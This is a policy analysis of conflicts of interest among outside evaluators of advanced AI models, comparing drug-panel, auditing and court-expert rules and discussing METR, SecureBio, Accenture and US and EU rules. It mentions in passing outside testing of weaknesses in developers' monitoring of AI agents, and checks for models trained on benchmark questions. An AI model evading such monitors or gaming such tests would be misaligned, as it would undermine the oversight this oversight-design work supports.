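The report lowered the value of the remaining claims that implants had caused disease throughout the body. Pointer told the researchers in October 1999 that the report had considerably affected settlement talks, although cases had been settling at about the same rate all along. Other judges cited it, usually with other scientific reviews, when they excluded testimony that linked implants to these diseases.

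The panel's influence is hard to separate from that of the other evidence. Independent scientific reviews reached similar conclusions, so judges might have excluded the same testimony without the panel. Lawyers' opinions of the panel mostly depended on whether it had helped their clients. The videos, which Pointer had considered the main product, were still not ready in March 2001, by which time most cases had settled.

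One federal judge kept the panel's findings from a jury, which awarded the plaintiff $10 million. The judge later overturned the award because it had no reliable scientific basis. Hooper and colleagues concluded that courts should appoint such panels only in extraordinary cases, mainly because of the cost and because it is hard to find people to serve. They added that a single neutral expert might be enough in many lawsuits.

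### What an opponent adds

The plaintiffs' lawyers found a $500 payment that the panel's own recruiters had missed. They had a strong reason to look, since discrediting one member might have discredited the whole report. They also had the power to demand documents and question him under oath. A drug regulator's staff have less to gain from finding a problem with an adviser they chose, and FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what advisers report.

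An opponent can also use an expert's record against her. Advocate Magazine's *Demer's paradigm for assessing biased insurance experts* describes a case in which a court inferred bias because an insurer's expert had rejected 13 out of 13 comparable claims of total disability. A fair expert who accepted half of such claims would reject 13 in a row about once in 8,000 times. If nine out of ten claims were unfounded, a fair expert would do so about a quarter of the time. The record is useful evidence only if someone knows roughly how many of the claims were valid.

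An opposing expert can challenge the science itself. She knows which studies the other expert has left out and which assumptions matter, and she can suggest questions that a lawyer would not think of. Experts may also exaggerate less when other specialists are present. One lawyer in the implant litigation said that the parties' experts were more candid in front of the neutral scientists and conceded points they normally would not have.

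These checks work badly if the people deciding the case cannot follow the argument. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) reports an experiment in which hearing competing experts did not, by itself, lead unsophisticated people to decide as well as sophisticated people. A regulator's committee has an advantage because its members are specialists who can often tell which expert is right.

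US judges reduce the problem by screening expert testimony before a jury hears it. Under federal rules, the party presenting an expert must show that her evidence is more likely than not to meet standards of reliability. The judge can leave remaining weaknesses to cross-examination only after the party has shown this, as IADC's *New Federal Rule of Evidence Rule 702 Fifth Circuit* explains. But judges, like jurors, are not usually scientists. Baker (2025) argues in *Statistical Learning Can Help the Judiciary Fulfill Its Gatekeeping Role* that partisan experts and increasingly complex science have made this screening harder.

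Adversarial questioning can also make experts less willing to serve and less open about their work. Some members of Pointer's panel were outraged that lawyers wanted their private notes. One replaced each draft of her work with the next because she expected such requests, which left fewer drafts for lawyers to examine. Pointer described a "cultural chasm" between scientists, who criticise the research, and lawyers, who also look for the researcher's motives.

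This approach depends on an opponent with enough money and expertise to find the weak points. The implant plaintiffs had a national committee of lawyers, but a drug company seeking approval usually faces no comparable opponent. To get the same protection as a court, a regulator would have to pay someone to argue against approval and give that person access to the company's data.

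## AI evaluators and their ties to developers

Someone evaluating an advanced AI model usually cannot demand documents, as a lawyer in a US lawsuit can, and sees only what the developer agrees to show. Most outside evaluators therefore depend on the companies they judge for access, and many have other ties to them. Several US states passed laws on evaluators in 2026, but their main deadlines fall in 2028 and 2029.

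### Who evaluates the most capable models

Most outside evaluation is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, a few developers took part, mostly under confidential, individually negotiated contracts. Most evaluators had the same access to a model as an ordinary user. Some developers mentioned outside evaluators in their reports without naming them.

The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm and how well their safeguards work. Government institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere also test models, sometimes together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes three joint exercises in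 which the lead institutes also ran the models, while Kenya's institute contributed translations and test tasks but had no documented part in running the models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested the safety of each other's systems. The evaluators in this arrangement have the necessary expertise, but they work for a direct competitor. Like the rival drug's investigator in the Hopveus case, each company could gain from judging the other harshly. But developers that test each other may also be lenient in the hope of getting the same treatment.

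In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedding" outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, then announced in October that a team from METR had begun work and that SecureBio was also an evaluator (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Such access is far more than most evaluators had a year earlier, but the developer still decides whom to invite. Guidance from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), likewise lets developers decide when to engage assessors and how deeply.

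Nobody seems to have published a count of the people qualified to evaluate AI systems. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, call the pool small and say it overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. A count would need a definition of "qualified", and they note that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators exist yet.

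METR's largest assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person. METR's *Updates* describe two other projects, in which outsiders looked for weaknesses in the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's system. A METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so money is not the only limit on this work.

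Kalkar and colleagues argue that the field also defines expertise too narrowly. Someone who tests how a hospital uses an AI system needs to know about hospitals, and may never have worked for or with a developer. Counting such people as experts would make the pool much larger. But it would help less with questions about how a developer trains its models or whether it could lose control of them, because experience inside a developer is most useful for those.

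### Equity, jobs, fees and access

Shares are the most obvious tie, since developers pay many of their researchers partly in equity. Past employment is another. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI, and so had Miles Brundage, who led the writing of the auditing proposals discussed below. People who have worked at a developer may still have friends there, or feel loyalty or resentment towards it.

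Evaluators differ in how they pay for their work:

| Evaluator | Fees from developers | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Free access and computing credits from developers |
| SecureBio | Sometimes, to cover costs | Access to unreleased models |
| Accenture | Yes, from Anthropic | Large customer of Anthropic |

The Accenture arrangement is the largest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Accenture was already the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better but said that neither was available. In its October statement, Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A contract of this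 size is difficult to reconcile with that standard.

METR avoids fees, but it still depends on developers for what it needs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, because the developer cannot take it back. It gives only partial marks for credits from a provider, since the provider can withdraw them. It also cites the argument that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure may avoid findings that put future access at risk, even if nobody asks them to. Access to a developer's unreleased models is harder to replace than a fee, because an evaluator can look for another client but cannot get the same access elsewhere.

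Social ties are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable relationships would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The second argument is stronger because it holds however honest METR's staff are, while the first depends on how close the individual friendships are.

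Other critics distrust evaluators because of their beliefs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people worried about AI catastrophes. Such a commitment would tend to make an evaluator more alarmed, while friendship with developers' staff would tend to make her more lenient, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel exactly. Kalkar and colleagues cite a related concern that evaluators and developers have similar ideas about which risks matter, so both could overlook the same problem.

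METR's published work gives some evidence against the charge of leniency. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating its own research and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and broadly worded questions. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so the critical review did not end the relationship. This case doesn't show how METR would treat a finding that threatened a developer's business, or how other developers would respond to criticism.

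### Brundage's rules for a small field

Brundage and colleagues start from the rules for financial auditors and loosen them where they expect a shortage. They would bar the lead auditor from holding direct equity in the developer under audit and require disclosure of indirect interests, such as a stake in a fund that owns the developer's shares. Everyone else on the audit could hold shares but would have to disclose them.

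They also support cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. If a long wait would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. For example, she might test the security of a training system she knows well, while someone else decides what the results mean for the company's overall risk. The auditor would have to explain any such exception and disclose it prominently.

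However, the lead auditor may know much less than the subcontractor and simply sign the subcontractor's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could serve as a front, but say this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rule. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. Having to sign gives lead auditors a reason to check the subcontractor's work, but they may still lack the knowledge to do it.

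Brundage and colleagues' other rules concern money. An audit firm's fee should not depend on the result, and the firm should keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often cap a single client's share of a firm's annual fees at 10 or 15 percent, but Brundage and colleagues doubt these caps would work for AI, because there are so few developers.

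Suppose an evaluator earns all its income from developers that pay equal fees. It needs at least ten clients to meet a 10 percent limit and seven to meet a 15 percent limit. If it worked for only the five companies on METR's list, each would supply 20 percent of its income. The evaluator would have to earn half its income from other work to reduce each company's share to 10 percent, or a quarter to reduce it to 15 percent.

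Accenture would pass either test easily. If Anthropic's $1 billion all went to Accenture in fees, that would be about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. But the Accenture staff who evaluate Anthropic might depend on this contract for nearly all their work. A limit on the share of a firm's revenue that comes from one client would not account for this dependence, and would favour large general firms over specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on clients outside the small group of leading developers.

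### What Anthropic's share listing changes

Requiring an evaluator to sell her shares works only if she can find a buyer. Brundage and colleagues pointed out in January 2026 that former employees of many developers could not easily sell their shares quickly because the companies were still private. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, so its former employees can now, in principle, sell theirs on any trading day. A deadline like the 30 days given to auditors who inherit a client's shares is now realistic.

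The listing does not remove the problem at once, because companies that go public usually bar employees and early investors from selling their shares for some months. It also changes nothing for developers that remain private. More people will own Anthropic indirectly as index funds buy its shares, so regulators will need to exempt diversified funds, as both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency do.

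The listing also gives evaluators who keep their shares a more immediate stake. For example, an evaluator with $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $60,000 the day she published a critical report that lowered the share price by 3 percent. She should sell before she starts work. Selling just before publication could break insider-trading law, because an evaluator with access like an employee's may know things that investors do not.

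### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written AEF-1, a voluntary standard for individual evaluations. It requires that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time to evaluate properly, and that they control the methods and the presentation of results. Their payment must not depend on the findings, and they must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

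AEF-1 is stricter about shares than Brundage's proposal. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it calls for the recusal of anyone who owns direct equity in the company under evaluation or has an immediate family member who does. If four members of a ten-person team owned such shares, AEF-1 would leave six people on the evaluation, while Brundage's rule would keep all ten as long as the leader was not one of the four. If those four were the only members who had trained a large model, their recusal could affect what the team is able to find.

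SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, shows how an evaluator can apply it. SecureBio states in each public report whether it received funding. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, to measure what the model could do if someone bypassed them. It also reports any access it lacked. A developer can see the report before publication and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but has no authority to remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds something, it says whether this materially affects its conclusions.

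AEF-1 depends on evaluators to enforce it on themselves and assumes they already have a developer's cooperation. An evaluator with little bargaining power could refuse a job that falls short of the standard, but the developer might then hire someone less demanding. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts partly to prevent this. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a developer withholds access without good reason, as financial auditors can.

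The people who write these rules generally belong to the field they would regulate. Brundage's 2026 paper has contributors from the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, and Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation. They have practical knowledge that a legislature lacks, but they may also gain if the law requires more evaluations. Developers take part too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design outside evaluations, and Google supported a report by the British research institute RUSI (2026) on secure outside access to models.

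### US laws and bills

American lawmakers differ on who may evaluate a developer. Many of their measures concern "independent verification organizations", bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems. The table is based on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of these measures as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who approves evaluators | Must developers use them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | A state agency | No |
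| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law (pilot) | A state department, up to five bodies | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Nobody specified | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | The state attorney general | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill | The Department of Commerce | Yes, every six months |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft | A federal AI testing centre | Yes, every six months |

California's law requires evaluators to show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers do not have to hire them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. In Connecticut, a company that passes an evaluation gains some support in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to volunteer for evaluation, but also to look for an evaluator likely to approve them.

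Illinois requires audits without creating a licence for auditors, the reverse of California's approach. Its auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers. If "financially independent" rules out taking a fee from the developer, someone else must pay for the audit. If it allows fees but rules out owning shares, the arrangement will resemble company auditing. Because no agency approves auditors in advance, the developer may have to judge first whether its own auditor qualifies.

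Ohio's bill would require licensed evaluators to be independent of the AI industry as a whole, and would let the state revoke a licence if an evaluator lost that independence. Read strictly, this requirement could exclude even an evaluator who splits her work among several developers.

Anthropic's own draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could have acted only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, which Kalkar and colleagues describe as 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the draft stronger than the FRONTIER AI Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden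 so much state law.

A licence would help most with ties that a developer has no reason to look for. It could also make the shortage worse if the agency judged independence by past employment alone. The agency would also need people with the same scarce expertise to judge whether an applicant's methods were sound.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. Members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and must publish a declaration of interests. The independence test covers the whole industry, while AEF-1's recusal rule covers only equity in the company under evaluation. The panel advises regulators, so developers do not choose its members, but many specialists could fail such a broad test.

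The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access when developers arrange the evaluations themselves. It describes this access only in general terms, leaving developers and evaluators to argue over what "appropriate" means for a particular model.

### FrontierMath and a hidden funder

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it, but their agreement prevented Epoch from saying so until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model that December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. Epoch chose the mathematicians who wrote the problems but did not consistently tell them who was paying.

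OpenAI could also see most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in January 2025 that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and that Epoch was withholding some problems to check OpenAI's results. He accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the funding.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. But before the disclosure, people who read about the score had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had seen the test, and mathematicians who objected to working for OpenAI did not know they were doing so. AEF-1 would have required disclosure of the funding. SecureBio limits developers' access to its tests by withholding the solutions to its private tests and keeping a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the secret ones, its developer may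 have trained it on the shared ones.

A benchmark of this kind is a relatively easy case because a computer can check the answer to each problem. With enough unseen problems, Epoch could detect an unfair advantage no matter who had paid for them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had no such answer key when it tried to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic invited METR to do the work, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free computing credits, mostly to analyse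 the data. Since no body yet licenses evaluators for this work, the public must rely largely on METR's own account of its ties.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. In its main analysis, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results and estimated that growth was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

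These ranges leave a lot of room for bias. An evaluator could have reported either almost no acceleration or almost a tripling by choosing a different analysis, without inventing any numbers. METR reduced this danger by publishing the alternatives. It is unclear which result would have suited Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, because investors might welcome faster progress but regulators might see it as a reason to intervene.

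Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

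That reason is plausible, and anyone who worries about fast AI development should take it seriously. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers must trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders cannot simply "verify" a developer's claims because the science of AI risk is too young to have settled methods for doing so. She thinks evidence has to be public so that researchers can argue about what it means. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compromise in which an oversight body receives the full report and the public receives a summary, but no such body existed in METR's case.

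Despite the redactions, METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic received these partly unwelcome findings even though it had chosen the evaluator and controlled what it could publish. But a developer that expected worse results could have declined to invite an evaluator at all.

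### Panels on AI-generated proofs

Developers have also asked outside experts to judge their models' scientific results. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

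On 30 November Anthropic published results from one of its models on lattice cryptography, which is meant to protect data from quantum computers. The results included a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack did not break the main US standards, though the group expected the attack to improve.

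Ties matter less here than in METR's assessment, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof. A biased mathematician cannot make an invalid step pass. But readers still depend on the panel to judge whether the formal statement captures what physicists mean by the theory, who deserves credit for it, and how soon governments should replace their encryption. From the label "outside experts", readers can learn only that the panel's members do not work for the developer, not who chose them, whether anyone paid them or whether they own the developer's shares.

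Cryptographers also got a second opinion within days from NIST, the US standards agency, which assessed Anthropic's results itself and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. NIST does not depend on Anthropic for money, but it had chosen those standards and so had a reason to defend them.

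## The precedents applied to one pool of AI specialists

Drug regulators, audit regulators and courts would choose very different panels from the same group of AI specialists. In a hypothetical case, a regulator must judge whether a developer's new model gives dangerous help in biology, such as coaching a novice through making a pathogen. The regulator can find only twelve people who know enough about both AI and biology.

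Three of the twelve each own $40,000 of the developer's publicly traded shares. Two left its staff six months ago and have sold their shares. Three are freelancers who test models, including the one under review, for this developer alone. Two work for a rival. One has advised every large developer on biological risks and finished her last contracts eight months ago. The last has no ties.

The table shows the most likely result under each set of rules. "Advise" means someone can give evidence but not vote. Company auditors don't vote, so in their column "vote" means joining the team that reaches the conclusion.

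| Specialists | FDA | European Medicines Agency | Company auditing | Party-appointed experts | Random assignment with central payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 shareholders | Vote with a waiver | Out unless they sell | Out unless they sell | Advise | Vote if drawn |
| 2 former employees | Vote with an authorisation | Advise | Out | Advise | Vote if drawn |
| 3 paid testers | Advise | Advise | Vote | Advise | Vote if drawn |
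| 2 employees of a rival | Advise | Out | Out | Advise | Vote if drawn |
| 1 adviser to every developer | Vote with an authorisation | Out | Vote | Advise | Vote if drawn |
| 1 without ties | Vote | Vote | Vote | Advise | Vote if drawn |
| **Possible voters** | **7** | **1 (4 after sales)** | **5 (8 after sales)** | **0** | **12** |

### Why the results differ

Officials have the most discretion under the FDA's rules. Only one specialist could vote without permission, but officials could easily justify admitting six more. The shareholders need a waiver because their publicly traded shares are worth more than the exemption limit, which the Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised from $5,000 to $15,000. The former employees and the adviser to every developer need only an appearance authorisation, because their paid work has ended.

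The law would also let officials grant waivers to the other five. But the testers would be reviewing their own work and, as the Department of Justice reads the law, the rival's employees would have a conflict through their employer.

Appearance authorisations are also a matter of judgment. The FDA's *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations* (2016), a draft guide, lists six factors for staff to weigh. A small pool of experts favours authorising a candidate, while a controversial subject weighs against it. Both apply to the biology panel, so two reasonable officials could disagree about the same person. They could also compromise by letting her join the discussion without voting, or by limiting her to giving a presentation and answering questions about it. GAO cites a count of 201 authorisations at 385 FDA meetings from 2008 to 2014.

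The European rules leave the fewest voters of any precedent except the courts, where experts don't vote. A shareholder could sell her shares and join at once, but the former employees and the adviser would have to wait three years after their work for the developer ended. The regulator could call any of the eleven people with ties as an expert witness if few others had the knowledge it needed. It would probably choose the former employees and the testers, who have inside knowledge of the model.

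The European Medicines Agency also counts contract research firms as drug companies. If AI panels applied the same rule, anyone employed by an evaluation firm that works for developers would count as industry staff and could not join a panel, even one reviewing a model the firm had never tested.

Company auditing rules are much more lenient toward the paid testers, because auditors normally take fees from the companies they judge. The rules would still exclude testers who had also helped design the model's safeguards, because they would be checking their own work. Former employees may not audit a period when they worked for the company, so the regulator would have to decide when work on the model began.

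In court, all twelve could give evidence, and a judge or jury would weigh it. The developer could hire almost any of them, but its opponent would have far fewer to choose from. A judge might bar the testers, the former employees and the adviser from helping the opponent if they knew the developer's secrets, and the shareholders would be reluctant to help. That would leave the rival's two employees and the person without ties. If the developer hired that person first and told her its strategy, the opponent would have only the rival's employees.

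Random assignment does not itself exclude anyone. If the regulator drew three names from all twelve, the chance that most of the panel had ties to this developer alone would be 76 percent (168 of 220 possible panels). If the shareholders sold their shares first, the chance would fall to 36 percent. Central payment would cover the testers' work for the panel, but they could still hope for more contracts from the developer. Random assignment therefore works only after another rule has removed the most serious ties.

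### Which rules AI evaluation can use

Most of these rules were made for products that stay the same during a review and for evidence that other people can examine, but an AI evaluation often has neither.

| Borrowed rule | Would it work for AI? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Selling shares before the work starts | Yes | Shares in private developers are hard to sell |
| Evidence from experts who don't vote | Yes | The voters must know enough to question them |
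| Public waivers | With changes | The public cannot see the evidence |
| Cooling-off periods | With changes | Knowledge may go out of date faster than loyalty |
| Random assignment | With changes | The developer can refuse access |
| Restrictions limited to one product | No | One model may support most of a developer's products |
| Opposing experts | Only if someone pays for an opponent | Few critics have the money or access |
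| Bonuses for accuracy | Only for tests that someone can repeat | Nobody may ever learn whether the verdict was right |

Publishing a full biology evaluation could help the people it is meant to stop. Brundage and colleagues note that even the test questions and answers may be too dangerous to release. This need for secrecy weakens the case for granting waivers to experts with conflicts of interest. Outsiders at an FDA meeting can judge the arguments of an adviser with a waiver for themselves, but at a closed meeting they would have to trust the official who let her in. The EU's Court of Justice faced the same problem in the Hopveus case and ruled out experts with conflicts. An AI regulator that meets in private should also grant very few waivers, though it can still publish its experts' industry ties.

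Thurnherr and colleagues point out that many biology tests can be written without a security clearance, such as those that measure how well a model helps with problems in ordinary laboratory methods.

Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. At that pace, a one-year cooling-off period spans about six releases and a three-year period about 18. By the time a former employee can vote, much of what she knew about the developer's models will be out of date, but she may still have friends there. A regulator can make her wait to vote but hear her evidence from the start of the waiting period.

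Recruitment must also be faster. Judge Pointer's panel on breast implants took more than two years to report, long enough for a dozen AI model releases. An AI regulator needs a standing pool of specialists whose industry ties it has already checked, and it must keep those checks up to date. The European Medicines Agency requires its experts to report at once if they intend to take a job with a drug company, and it then removes them from all its work. The same rule would suit AI, where a developer could offer an evaluator a job during a review.

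A panel's verdict can go out of date too. Brundage and colleagues want approvals to lapse automatically when a model changes in an important way, but they acknowledge that experts have not agreed on how big a change must be to count.

**One model can underlie many products.** Drug regulators can often bar an expert from advising on one product without barring her from advising on others. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) gives the example of a researcher whose university is helping a company develop a kidney dialysis device. She may not advise the government on that device, but she may advise it on the company's heart device because that advice is unlikely to affect the university's contract.

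AI developers' products are harder to separate because a developer may sell the same model for conversation, programming and laboratory work. An expert paid by the developer to test the model's programming skills may lose work if the biology panel delays the release. An AI regulator should therefore treat a tie to any part of a developer's business as a tie to the model.

Factories in Gujarat had to accept the auditor randomly assigned to them. AI developers control access to their models, so without a similar legal duty they could turn an assigned evaluator away. Even if evaluators were paid centrally, they would still have a reason to soften their findings to keep access to future models.

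Kalkar and colleagues would let an independent arbitrator decide what a developer must show. If evidence were still missing, the evaluator could report that she couldn't reach a conclusion. That finding would need a consequence, such as a delay in the model's release, because otherwise a developer with a dangerous model would rather withhold the evidence than fail the test.

Developers could reasonably object that an evaluator they did not choose might leak their secrets. Kalkar and colleagues reply that an oversight body could check evaluators' security and have them work in controlled environments that limit copying. This should answer most of the objection, though even a trustworthy evaluator who later works for a competitor will remember what she learned.

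AI evaluation has no opposing side. A rival developer would have good reason to challenge a favourable evaluation, but no company would willingly show its unreleased model to a competitor's staff. A regulator could instead pay a second team to challenge the first team's conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues propose a protected fund for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block.

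The accuracy bonuses for pollution auditors in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure the same pollution. A panel that approves an AI model may never find out whether it was right. A year without an attack is weak evidence that the model was safe to approve, and if an attack happened, investigators might not be able to tell how much the model had helped.

Some of the work is easier to check. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests, as in Gujarat, if the developer kept an unchanged copy of the model. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest hiding test cases in evaluators' routine work, an idea based on forensic laboratories' proficiency tests. For example, a regulator could train a model to have a harmless hidden skill and see which evaluators found it. This would catch evaluators who test carelessly, but not those who test carefully and then judge the results leniently.

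### Proposals to change who pays

Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and those securities lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed.

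To avoid a similar problem, Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed a common fund that would choose and pay evaluators. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to reduce antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. Evaluators would also have to move to another developer after a set period.

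The fund would be small next to what developers may spend on evaluators they choose themselves. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture implies about $200 million a year from Anthropic alone, four times the largest contribution in the plan. The charge would also be fairer if it were based on total spending on computing rather than on capital spending, which may be low for a developer that rents its computing power.

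A more serious objection is that a developer could stop contributing after a bad result. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, is partly protected against this. Meta put $130 million into a trust and cannot take it back, but the board still relies on Meta to add more. Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory, as it is for the public companies that fund the PCAOB and the drug companies that pay for FDA reviews.

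Under their proposal, evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a detailed plan. A committee would reject bidders without the necessary skills or security and only then compare prices. The developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest, but could not choose who got the job. The fund would pay the evaluator as she completed agreed stages of the work, whatever she found.

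This would make evaluators dependent on the committee instead of the developer. The committee's members would also need to understand AI evaluation, so they would come from the same small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised evaluators and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most advanced AI. Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms, recusal and rotation of assignments to limit favouritism. These safeguards would help, but committee members would still know many of the bidders.

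In Appendix G, Brundage and colleagues consider other sources of money, including insurers, regulators and businesses that use AI in high-risk work. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. But this incentive is weaker for catastrophes. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses no more from $100 billion of damage than from $1 billion, so it has little reason to pay for tests that could distinguish the two risks. Koivula and Tlaie also think insurance would need strong liability laws to work. Businesses that buy AI would have even less reason to pay for research on pathogens, since they mainly need to know whether the product does their work reliably.

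Governments could also develop the tests themselves. Thurnherr and colleagues say this would provide independence and access to classified information, but would be expensive and do little to help outside evaluators grow. The case for government-developed tests is strongest for subjects such as pathogens, where a mistake could harm many people with no connection to the developer.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one source, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. In January 2026 they called for progress towards new payment models by the end of the year. Anthropic still paid Accenture directly when it hired the firm as an evaluator that September.

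A regulator could begin by appointing AI evaluators itself and making the companies pay for them, which would be easier to set up than a central fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can do this when it wants an expert to review a financial firm, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. The expert has less reason to please the firm because the regulator decides who gets the next job. Using this arrangement for AI would deal with the main weakness that let banks shop for credit ratings.

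### Whether ties to several developers cancel

An adviser who has worked for every large developer has no obvious reason to favour one of them, but she may favour the industry. Suppose a specialist's bias is 4 points towards her own client plus 2 towards the industry. Someone tied only to the developer being evaluated then has a bias of 4 + 2 = 6 in its favour, while a rival's employee has a bias of −4 + 2 = −2. If both join the panel, their average bias is 2, because their company loyalties cancel but their sympathy for the industry does not. The adviser to every developer would also have a bias of about 2, or more if the industry provides most of her income.

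Consultants to rival developers may balance each other when the panel compares how dangerous their models are. But a strict limit on how much dangerous help any model may give would cost every developer money. When the panel considers such a limit, adding consultants from more developers would make it look balanced without making it less biased.

The evidence from drug panels fits either view. Pham-Kanter's estimate for advisers with mixed ties was too imprecise to show that their biases cancelled out. Lurie and colleagues found support for sponsors' drugs among competitors' consultants, which is what a shared sympathy for the industry would produce.

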